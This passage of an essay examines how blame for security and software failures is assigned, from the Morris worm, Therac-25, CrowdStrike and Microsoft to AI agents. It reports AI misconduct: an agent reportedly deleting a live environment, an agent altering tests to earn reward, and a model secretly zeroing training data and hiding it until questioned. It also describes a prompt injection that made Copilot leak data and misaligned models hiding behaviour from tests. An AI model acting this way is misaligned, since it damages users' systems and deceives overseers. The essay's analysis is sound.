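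Two break-ins later that year help to separate the vendors' share of the blame from the administrators'. In October 1988, the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed its own version of Unix, had issued a correction for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Administrators were at fault at Mitre, a research corporation, where staff installed the correction on many computers but missed the one that intruders entered. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the fault was a vendor's. The laboratory had installed Berkeley's correction where it could, but the vendor of its other machines had not supplied one, and the laboratory lacked the source code to make its own. For the worm itself, Morris bears most of the blame because he chose to exploit the flaws, and he alone chose the one-in-seven rule. The software's designers and vendors bear more of the remaining blame than the people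 who ran it, since only designers and vendors could fix it for everyone.

### When a system obeys its rule and still fails

Dijkstra blamed "the programmer", but his own account of programming allows for the specifier to be at fault. He called a program "half a conjecture". The other half is the specification, and the full conjecture is that the program satisfies it. A programmer can prove this conjecture and still have a system that lets intruders in, if the specification doesn't rule them out.

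Suppose a company has an automated phone line that unlocks employees' accounts. Its written rule is to unlock an account if the caller gives the employee's staff number and date of birth. An intruder finds both in a leaked personnel file, calls, and gets in. The program followed the rule exactly, but the rule admits anyone who knows those two facts, when the company meant it to admit only the employee. This is a specification error. If the program had unlocked accounts when only one of the facts matched, it would have broken the rule, and that would be a design error.

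In a design error, the program admits different callers from those the rule admits. In a specification error, the rule admits different callers from those the company wants to admit, which can happen even when the program follows the rule exactly. Dijkstra's proofs would establish that the program follows the rule, but they cannot establish that the rule matches what the company wants, because nobody has written that down except in the faulty rule.

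The worm exploited both kinds of mistake to get into other machines. The program that failed to check the length of its input had a design error. The "trusted host" feature, which let people move between certain computers without entering a password again, worked as its designers intended. The GAO said it was a convenience, not a hole in the software, but it helped the worm spread quickly within local networks.

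By the same distinction, the New York Times misdescribed Morris's mistake. The one-in-seven rule was not a design error as defined here, because the worm followed the rule, and the rule itself defeated Morris's purpose of staying unnoticed. The check that could fail on a busy machine was a design error. Morris wrote both the rule and the code, so he was at fault either way. In a company the distinction often does affect who is at fault, because a manager or customer may write a rule that a programmer implements faithfully, and calling the resulting failure the programmer's error would blame the wrong person.

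### Evidence that better design prevents failures

If designers are at fault, changing how they build things should prevent failures. The best evidence comes from memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. A flaw of this kind let the worm in through unchecked input. Spafford predicted that programmers would keep using the dangerous routines and that new flaws might appear as memories of the worm faded. Memory-safety flaws did remain common for decades, particularly in software written in C and C++.

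Google took a different approach with Android. From about 2019 it wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which automatically prevent most of these mistakes, and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google reported in November 2025 that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

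Google also compared the languages directly. It had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. Its older C and C++ code had contained closer to 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to search it, and Google added other protections over the same period. But these differences alone are very unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

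The Android results support blaming design and count against blaming the individual programmer. Google gave its programmers Rust, a language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects many of their mistakes, so it did not need programmers who never made any. Dijkstra ridiculed the idea that programmers' troubles came from a lack of good tools, which he associated with the "snake oil business". He seems to have been wrong about this, although he would have liked that, for most code, the Rust compiler requires a limited proof that the program handles memory safely.

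Better programming languages help much less with specification errors. If the company in the earlier example rewrote its phone line's software in Rust, the intruder with the leaked file would still get in.

### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

The premise that people chose the construction is easy to accept for the Morris worm, because one person wrote it and set the ratio, but harder to accept for a trained system. The makers of a modern AI model choose its training data, its general structure and the behaviour they will reward. A training procedure then adjusts a vast number of internal values until the model scores well. No engineer writes an instruction telling a coding agent to delete a working environment when it meets a fault, so if the agent does this, nobody can point to the line where a programmer made the error.

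The premise that a machine's construction and inputs determine what it does also needs a small correction. Many AI models use random numbers when producing their answers, so the same request can lead to different actions. Construction and inputs determine only the probability of each action. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a designer who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has still made a choice.

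Johnson anticipated the problem of programs that learn. She imagined one, similar to the Morris worm, that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns the most efficient way into each kind of machine. Over time, neither its designer nor its user can know precisely how it works. Johnson thought their ignorance did not excuse them, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn" and releasing something they do not understand is risky.

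This is in some tension with the rest of her paper, where she accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. Her two claims are consistent only if the charge against the designer is recklessness, which is what Cornell's commission charged Morris with. The designer could not have foreseen the particular harm, but could have foreseen that a program of this kind might do some harm. That charge is serious, but it depends on how large the risk was and what the designer knew, so it does not follow simply from a person having built the machine.

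*The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson 2020) contains the most direct reply to the objection about training. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its regulation, argues that a system is still designed when part of the design process is automated. People choose the learning algorithm and the data. They decide when the system is good enough to release, how to test for that, and whether to go on testing if it keeps learning in use. They can document each of these decisions, so a court or regulator can ask to see the records. She compares this with a company audit, which checks whether employees followed proper procedures without examining how their brains work.

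This is a good argument for holding makers to account, even when nobody can explain a model's inner workings. It is weaker as an account of what caused a given failure. Records may show that a company tested its model carefully, or skipped a test it should have run, without showing why the model deleted a database once and left it alone a thousand other times. Bryson also writes that responsibility "is not a fact of nature". In her view, societies decide where human responsibility ends, and no finding in biology or computer science settles the question for them. So her argument gives a reason to assign responsibility to makers, but it does not discover that they are responsible, as the argument from premises promised to do.

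Dijkstra's warning also applies to Bryson's confidence in testing. She points out that people can treat an obscure system as a sealed box, vary the inputs and observe the outputs. But someone can give an AI agent almost any instruction in almost any environment, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so passing the tests shows only that the agent behaved well in the cases they tried. The makers of a trained system usually cannot prove it correct either, because they have no complete specification to prove it against. For example, a reward for passing software tests is only a rough statement of what the makers want. An agent could earn it by altering the tests, and the fault would then be a specification error in the training itself.

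An opponent can object that if designers are responsible for what a machine does because they trained and released it, then parents and employers should be responsible for thefts by their adult children and employees. Parents shape a child's character and employers choose whom to hire, yet we don't usually call such a theft their failure, even indirectly. Johnson would answer that the thief could freely form an intention to steal and a machine cannot. Her answer will be less persuasive to readers who doubt that such freedom exists, or who think a machine might one day have something like it. Others worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Defenders of the design view reply that people who release an unpredictable system are responsible for such harm because they released it.

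Even if designers and specifiers are at fault, it is often unclear who made the relevant choice. Morris decided on his own when to release his worm. With a coding agent, one company may train the model, another may build the tool around it and set its default permissions, and a customer may connect it to live systems. Each chose part of how the system was built, and an engineer at any of them may have had little say over the release date.

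## The view that the organisation is at fault

The organisation sets the deadlines, staffing, budgets and rules about who checks whose work that engineers work under, and many safety researchers think that most serious failures begin there. They accept that operators and programmers make mistakes, but argue that an investigator who finds a human error should go on to ask why the action made sense to the person and why nothing caught it. An investigator who stops at the error will probably recommend retraining or dismissing one person, and the next person will then work under the same conditions.

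### Four accounts of how accidents happen

The idea comes largely from the study of nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He focused on systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time, and which are "tightly coupled", meaning that one event quickly sets off the next and leaves little slack in which to intervene. Perrow argued that such a system will sooner or later have a serious accident in which several small failures combine. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable, even if rare. An investigator who follows Perrow looks for the unexpected interaction and the missing slack. Perrow was pessimistic about remedies because every added safety device also adds complexity.

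The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), separated active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effects appear almost at once. A latent failure is an earlier decision, usually by a designer or manager, that may do no harm for years. At Equifax, the missed patch was an active failure and the lapsed certificate a latent one. Reason later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, which let an accident through when their holes line up. An investigator using this model lists every defence that should have stopped the failure, then asks why each one didn't and whose decision had weakened it.

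Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, contrasts an "old view" of human error, in which a basically safe system fails because unreliable people work in it, with a "new view", in which the error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. Dekker assumes that people do what seems reasonable given their goals and what they can see, so he wants investigators to reconstruct the situation as it looked before anyone knew the outcome. He distrusts statements about what somebody "should have" done because they describe events that did not happen, without explaining the ones that did.

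Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a loss of control. In her account, safety depends on constraints, such as a rule that a radiation beam must never fire at full strength without a filter in its path. People and devices at every level, from the regulator down to the machine, have to enforce these constraints, and they need accurate feedback to do so. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. An investigator following Leveson's approach asks who had to enforce each broken constraint, what power they had and what information reached them.

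Perrow holds that accidents are inevitable in some systems, which puts the fault mainly on whoever chose to build or run such a system. Leveson holds that better control would have prevented these accidents, so the fault lies with whoever failed to provide it.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The founding software case is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. These were accidents rather than security failures, since nobody had broken into the machines, but the same questions of fault apply to a breach.

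At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed each time it stopped, until the machine suspended treatment at the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. This could easily be called operator error, since the operator kept restarting a machine that kept reporting a fault.

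Leveson and Turner found that pressing the key was standard procedure. It was also reasonable, given what operators knew. A therapist at another clinic reported around 40 malfunctions on some days, nearly all harmless. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

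The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop the beam if the machine is in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years with very little documentation. The company's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justification. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks prevented injuries. This is good evidence that the programmer's mistake alone was not enough to cause the deaths.

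Blaming the designers cannot explain how AECL behaved once patients had been hurt, though it could explain everything so far. When a hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked in June 1985 whether the machine could have caused an overdose, AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It still claimed that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it by pressing a key, AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three.

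In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no similar incidents had occurred. It gave the Tyler hospital much the same assurance after an overdose there in March. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed another patient. Nobody found the software error until then. Another overdose followed at Yakima in January 1987.

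AECL had no reliable way of following up reports of injuries, so a report from one hospital did not lead to warnings at others. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Leveson and Turner concluded that it was misleading to blame the accidents on a software error alone, because "there will always be another bug". They had strong evidence of what AECL did but weaker evidence of why, because they could not examine the company's management and had to infer much about it from letters. Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

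### Six missed chances at CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, but the crash was still a security failure because owners could not use their systems. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published 18 days later, explains the fault in detail.

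CrowdStrike's software compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends out in frequent updates. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that supplied values for the comparison provided only 20. This made no difference for months, because every pattern of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value. One of the patterns sent out on 19 July required the 21st value, and the software crashed when it tried to read it. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

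CrowdStrike listed six findings, each of which amounts to a check that was missing or did not work.

| Check | Why the fault got through | What a working check would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fields when building the software | Nobody compared the 21 fields with the 20 values | Revealed the mismatch before the February release |
| Block reads past the end of the list | The software had no such check here | Prevented this crash |
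| Test the new type of pattern | The test patterns all had a wildcard in the last field | Exposed the fault during development |
| Validate each update | The validator assumed that 21 values were available | Rejected the July update |
| Run each new pattern in the real software | CrowdStrike had stress-tested only a test pattern | Crashed a test machine instead of customers' machines |
| Release in stages | The July patterns had no staged release | Limited the damage to the first group of customers |

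It is hard to single out one of these as the error. The mismatch came first but did no harm for five months. The missing check on reads was closest to the crash, though it would not have mattered if the numbers had matched. Any of the first five checks would probably have prevented the outage, and the sixth would have made it much smaller. CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of issues.

Whoever wrote the July pattern was the last person to act before the crash. By CrowdStrike's account, that person used a field that the company's own definition listed as available, so there was no operator error. Reason's model fits the case well because all the failures were latent. Blaming design is also partly justified, since both the mismatch and the unguarded read were design errors. A memory-safe language would have prevented the bad read, but the software might still have halted and crashed Windows.

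CrowdStrike's account explains less well why the company worked this way. Its sixth finding states only that new patterns "should be deployed in a staged rollout", without explaining why they had not been. The rest of the document partly explains this. CrowdStrike regarded the patterns as "configuration data", not code. Each new version of its Windows software went through Microsoft's certification tests, but patterns issued later did not. The patterns also had to go out quickly because they responded to new attacks. Presumably either somebody decided that speed justified the risk of updating every customer at once, or nobody considered the question. Dekker or Leveson would want to know which, but a company investigating itself has little reason to publish the answer.

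### The Cyber Safety Review Board on Microsoft

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under a 2021 executive order to study major incidents and publish the lessons. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined Microsoft's part in an intrusion by a group linked to China. The group entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. It had a signing key, a secret that let it pass as legitimate users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021.

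The Board found that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage in 2021, had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, and had no alarm for old keys. A separate flaw let a key intended for consumer accounts open government and business mail. The State Department discovered the intrusion, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The Board wrote that any one of the failings "might be understandable", but that together they pointed to failures in Microsoft's governance and culture.

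A long list of errors doesn't prove that a company has a bad culture, because a diligent investigator with hindsight could probably compile one after a breach at any large company. The Board's better evidence came from comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google, for example, had reworked its identity system after attacks in 2009 and replaced keys automatically where it could. The Board relied partly on what these competitors said about themselves. But if they had controls that Microsoft lacked, it is hard to argue, as Perrow might, that an intrusion of this kind was bound to happen.

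The Board blamed Microsoft's practices without knowing how the intruders had obtained the key, because the key would have been useless to them if Microsoft had retired it, however they had stolen it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but could not establish how the key was stolen. In September 2023 it published a post giving a probable explanation, soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, and did not correct the post until March 2024.

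The Board has had no members since January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them all in a memo citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The dismissals stopped a review of Chinese intrusions into American telecoms networks. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service and US air traffic control suffered major failures within two days of each other. The organisations concerned largely investigated themselves. Microsoft's preliminary findings again described a combination of causes: a defect introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and almost 14% of capacity already offline for an unrelated reason.

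The old Board might not have helped with these outages. None of its three completed reviews concerned an accident, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it had no safeguard against conflicts of interest.

Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November on a bill that would place a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create an independent board with subpoena power. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, this board would also investigate failures of oversight at AI companies such as OpenAI. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

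### Applying the method to AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the approach to failures involving agents, sorting causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and surrounding code. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a misleading web page or more access than the task needs. A cognitive error is a visible failure by the agent to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out its choice. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. In their scheme, cognitive errors arise from the other two kinds of factor, much as Reason's active failures follow latent ones.

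The December 2025 outage at AWS shows what the scheme covers and what it leaves out. Kiro's reported choice to delete the environment would be a cognitive error in decision-making. The engineer's broad permissions, which the agent used, would be a contextual factor, and Kiro's default settings would be a system factor. But the scheme has no obvious place for the lack of a second person's approval, or for any pressure on staff to use the tool. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme that builds on Reason's work and has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. Their own three categories have no equivalent, so an investigator who used them alone could examine the agent thoroughly but overlook management's role in the failure.

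Missing records are a more immediate problem. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to identify the instructions as hostile or had identified them and complied anyway. These errors would need different repairs, and an investigator would need the agent's full activity log and written reasoning to distinguish them, though this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact version of the system and a description of its tools. Developers would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request.

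Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to propose what reports should record when someone attacks an agent. A report would state how much autonomy the design allowed the agent and how much it exercised, and which tools were available and which it used. It would also record who delegated the task, whose identity the agent acted under, and what the agent read from or wrote to its memory. In the AWS case, such a report could have settled whether Kiro had asked for approval and whether the engineer had given it.

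Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that every component may work as expected while their interaction causes the failure, which is close to Perrow's account. An investigator then needs logs of the messages between components as well as logs of each component. Such logs are expensive to keep and may expose private data or trade secrets. EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory might escape notice for longer, and by then the early logs may be gone. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so the proposal calls for records that are hard to tamper with.

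In the United States, reporting rules are still being developed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's AI task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and asked a defence official to design a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that a duty to report does not guarantee an outside investigation. OpenAI notified the EU authorities when its agents breached Hugging Face, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

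### Whether anyone is left to blame

Critics object that blaming the whole organisation lets each person in it escape blame. If every error has a cause further up, the operator can point to the manager, the manager to the budget and the board to the market. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls a version of this the problem of "many hands". The search for causes also has no natural end, and Reason himself asked in 1999 whether investigators were searching too widely.

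Defenders reply that organisations need a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but remain answerable for reckless or malicious acts. They argue that punishing honest mistakes makes people hide them, so the organisation learns nothing until something worse happens. European aviation law takes this approach, protecting staff whose actions fit their training and experience but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as proof that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of the person reporting, and they suggest something similar for AI.

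Reason recommended a substitution test to help draw the line. The investigator asks whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. The Hamilton operator passes easily, and so does whoever wrote CrowdStrike's July pattern. Robert Morris fails, because few programmers would have released a worm they could not recall. The objection therefore fails against the usual form of just culture, which still blames people for recklessness.

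The test works less well for managers. If a whole industry rushes its releases, another manager in the same job might well have done the same, so they all pass. Comparison with other companies, as in the Board's review of Microsoft, helps only when some of them behave better. Dekker adds that "gross negligence" is a judgement rather than a fact, so it matters who makes it. A company that judges its own staff may be lenient towards the executives who set the deadlines. The Board avoided that conflict of interest, but it blamed Microsoft as a company. It asked the chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for carrying out reforms, but did not say who should answer for the earlier decision to stop replacing keys.

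Just culture encourages people to give honest accounts by removing the fear of punishment, but this does not make an AI agent's account more reliable. The people who work with the agent still need protection from punishment. If a company disciplines every engineer who approves a bad action by an agent, its engineers will have good reason not to report the bad actions they only just caught.

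## The view that the machine itself acted

Some writers hold that a machine's behaviour can be a cause in its own right, so an account of a failure that names only users, designers and managers is incomplete. The philosopher Daniel Dennett claims that people predict some machines best by treating them as if they pursued goals. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders go further and count some programs as moral agents, but they do not think programs deserve blame. Andreas Matthias goes furthest in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argues that some harmful behaviour is the machine's own and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

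### Predicting a machine by its goals

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and goals, and expects it to act sensibly on them. A person playing against a chess computer cannot calculate what its circuits will do and has not read its program, but can expect it to capture an undefended queen because it "wants" to win.

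In an incident described in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux began posting its own source code in a shared chat channel. It had mistaken its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and it posted the code to compare itself with that copy. Crediting Flux with this belief and this goal, as the intentional stance does, explains an otherwise baffling act. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat also needs to take the design stance and examine how the channel labelled Flux's messages.

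People can find a goal to fit almost any action after the event, so a better test of such an explanation is whether the goal predicts what the machine does in new conditions. If Kiro deleted the AWS environment to clear a fault quickly, it should usually leave the environment alone when offered an equally quick repair. If it kept deleting environments anyway, the explanation would be wrong.

Researchers often use the language of goals in this limited way. *Agents of Chaos* cites Dennett and says that words such as "believed" refer only to the agents' observable behaviour and their own reports. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. Dijkstra would have objected to the wording of both papers, but neither claims that the machine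 has a mind.

Taking Dennett's stance and treating Kiro as goal-directed may help AWS predict what it will do, but does not establish who is to blame for the outage. In a 1997 essay on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett accepted that a machine could in principle be to blame, but only if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires.

### Agency without blame

Floridi and Sanders separated agency from blame in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They count a system as an agent if it and its environment act on each other (interactivity), it can change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and its experience can change the rules it follows (adaptability). They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or harm, even if it has no feelings, intentions or mind.

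The Morris worm would probably fail this test because its rules stayed the same as it spread. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* are more likely to pass, since they could rewrite the files containing their own operating instructions. The answer also depends on what the observer can see. A program may look adaptable to a user but not to a programmer who can read its fixed rules. Even the makers of a trained AI model cannot read such rules from it, so they are in much the same position as the user.

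Floridi and Sanders call such an agent "accountable" but not "responsible". They mean that it is the source of a harm and that people should correct it, not that it owes anyone an explanation. They propose monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without keeping a backup. Companies already do all this with faulty software, so in practice the proposal mainly changes where an investigation stops. Floridi and Sanders wanted people to accept that the source of a harm is sometimes not a human being, and to stop looking for a culprit in those cases.

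That advice is risky in security because a company could name its agent as the source, delete it and leave the permissions unchanged. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Johnson, who denies that computers can intend anything, would add that calling a machine a "moral agent" encourages companies to do this. Floridi and Sanders can reply that people can find the source of a harm and still blame a person, but they give investigators no reason to keep looking for one.

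Actor-network theory goes further still by describing people and devices in the same terms from the start. Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and other sociologists of science developed it from the late 1970s. *Rethinking the Human–Technical Split in Cybersecurity* (Vuorinen, 2026) applies it to security. In this theory, anything that affects its surroundings is an actor, including the chair that lets Vuorinen sit and write. A new employee and a piece of malicious code both change a network by joining it, and an analyst should describe both changes in the same way. Vuorinen finds the same equal treatment in "zero trust" security, in which a system keeps checking every user and device and trusts none of them by default.

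The theory is most useful for countering the habit of sorting causes into "human" and "technical" before examining them. Vuorinen advises security staff to pause whenever they do this. Amazon's phrase "a user access control issue" merits such a pause, because a permission is a technical setting that records somebody's decision about whom to trust.

Calling a device an actor does not imply that it shares blame equally with people, or that it deserves any. In a 1994 essay, Latour rejected both "guns kill people" and "people kill people", arguing that a person holding a gun is a different actor from the person or the gun alone. This describes how the shooting became possible, but a court would still try the person, because only the person could have understood a reason not to shoot. The theory's definition of an actor is also too broad to settle whether an AI agent is special. Under that definition,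 a failing disk that loses a database and an agent that deletes one are both actors, but most people who ask whether the machine acted want to know how the two cases differ.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias's general argument has five premises:

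1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator control by specifying what the machine will do. The operator therefore answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
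4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has better information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give these machines up.

He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. This responsibility gap concerns the people around the machine, and he does not say that the machine itself is guilty.

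The requirement of control is plausible, but it leaves open what a person has to control. Matthias means the machine's particular action, but people are often at fault for creating a risk even when they could not have foreseen how it would turn out. A driver who takes a car with bad brakes into a crowded street is at fault without knowing whom it will hit. Matthias stresses that machines that learn by trial and error are bound to make errors, so a manufacturer who accepts his account knows to expect them. A company deciding whether to sell a lift needs statistics such as a finding that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, though Matthias dismisses such figures because they cannot guarantee that a given lift will work.

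His claim about learning applies less well to today's coding agents than to the lift. Companies generally finish training a model before releasing it, and its internal values then stay fixed, so they can test the version customers will use. The agent's behaviour still varies with its instructions, its files and the notes it keeps, and nobody can test every combination. However, people can limit what a machine does without predicting its choices. For example, the lift's maker could add a fixed rule that some lift must answer every call within five minutes.

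Matthias treats impractical supervision as if it were impossible. His best example is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places that have no pathologist, where requiring an expert to confirm each result would defeat the purpose. Few software companies are in that position. A company that drops checks to save time has chosen to give up control, so it cannot use that loss of control as an excuse.

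He is probably right that people will not give up learning machines, but they rarely have to choose between using one and banning it. A company can use a coding agent without giving it permission to delete a live database.

These objections support Johnson and Bryson, who each reply in their own way that releasing something unpredictable can itself be blameworthy. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". He is right that it is different, because it concerns the decision to sell the lifts and not the delay on the 34th floor. Suppose two companies release the same agent after equally careless testing, and only one company's copy ever erases a hospital's records. People would blame that company much more, and the careless testing cannot explain the difference.

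The reply also fails when a company tested its agent well, warned its customers and limited what the agent could reach. If a rare failure still happens, there may be nobody to blame. This is less alarming than Matthias suggests, as his own comparison shows. He says that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias also makes the gap look wider than it is by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. The law can sometimes make a company pay without finding it at fault.

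Later writers apply the argument to AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) bases the responsibility gap on the lack of complete control over an agent by users, developers, deployers and third parties. This standard is too high, because an employer lacks complete control of its staff and still answers for much of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes Matthias's claim more defensible by treating it as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. *Acting with AI* (2026) rejects autonomy as an excuse but also denies that every harm is the act of one party. A user gives an instruction, the agent picks its tools, looks at the results and may revise its intermediate aims, and the harm results from the whole sequence. On that account several people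 can each bear part of the blame, which leaves much less of it unassigned.

### Why misalignment is a separate category

AI safety researchers have a more practical reason to treat the machine's behaviour as a cause in its own right, because the repair depends on what went wrong inside it. They did not always separate misalignment from accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used "accident" for any unintended harm from a poorly designed learning system, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

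Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses finer categories, including misuse, mistakes and misalignment. In misuse, a person directs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

Each category calls for a different defence. Against misuse, a company can restrict who has access, watch for suspicious customers and train the model to refuse. These measures do little to prevent mistakes by an honest customer's agent. Better testing, clearer instructions and requests for confirmation are more useful there. A misaligned model may defeat these as well, because it may behave well during tests and conceal what it is doing. The company then has to treat the model as a potentially untrustworthy insider, limit its access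 and monitor it with a separate system. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but if it is misaligned it can do more damage and hide it better.

An experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog shows why "accident" is a poor word for some of these cases. In a test set in an AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of the data for a training run with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but reported it to the researchers. Concealment is evidence against a simple mistake, because a system cannot conceal a departure from its instructions that it has not detected. The experiment shows only that such behaviour is possible, and Anthropic, which published it, competes with Google.

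The weak point of DeepMind's definition is the word "knowingly", since investigators cannot observe what a model knows. They have to infer it from the model's written reasoning, whether it hid anything and how it behaves when conditions change, which amounts to taking Dennett's intentional stance. Misalignment is often just a specification error in the training, as a critic from the design school can point out, but the category is still useful. It describes the fault in the model, while "specification error" describes how a person may have put it there. An engineer has to know the fault to choose a defence, even when the maker is entirely to blame for it.

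### The espionage campaign of 2025

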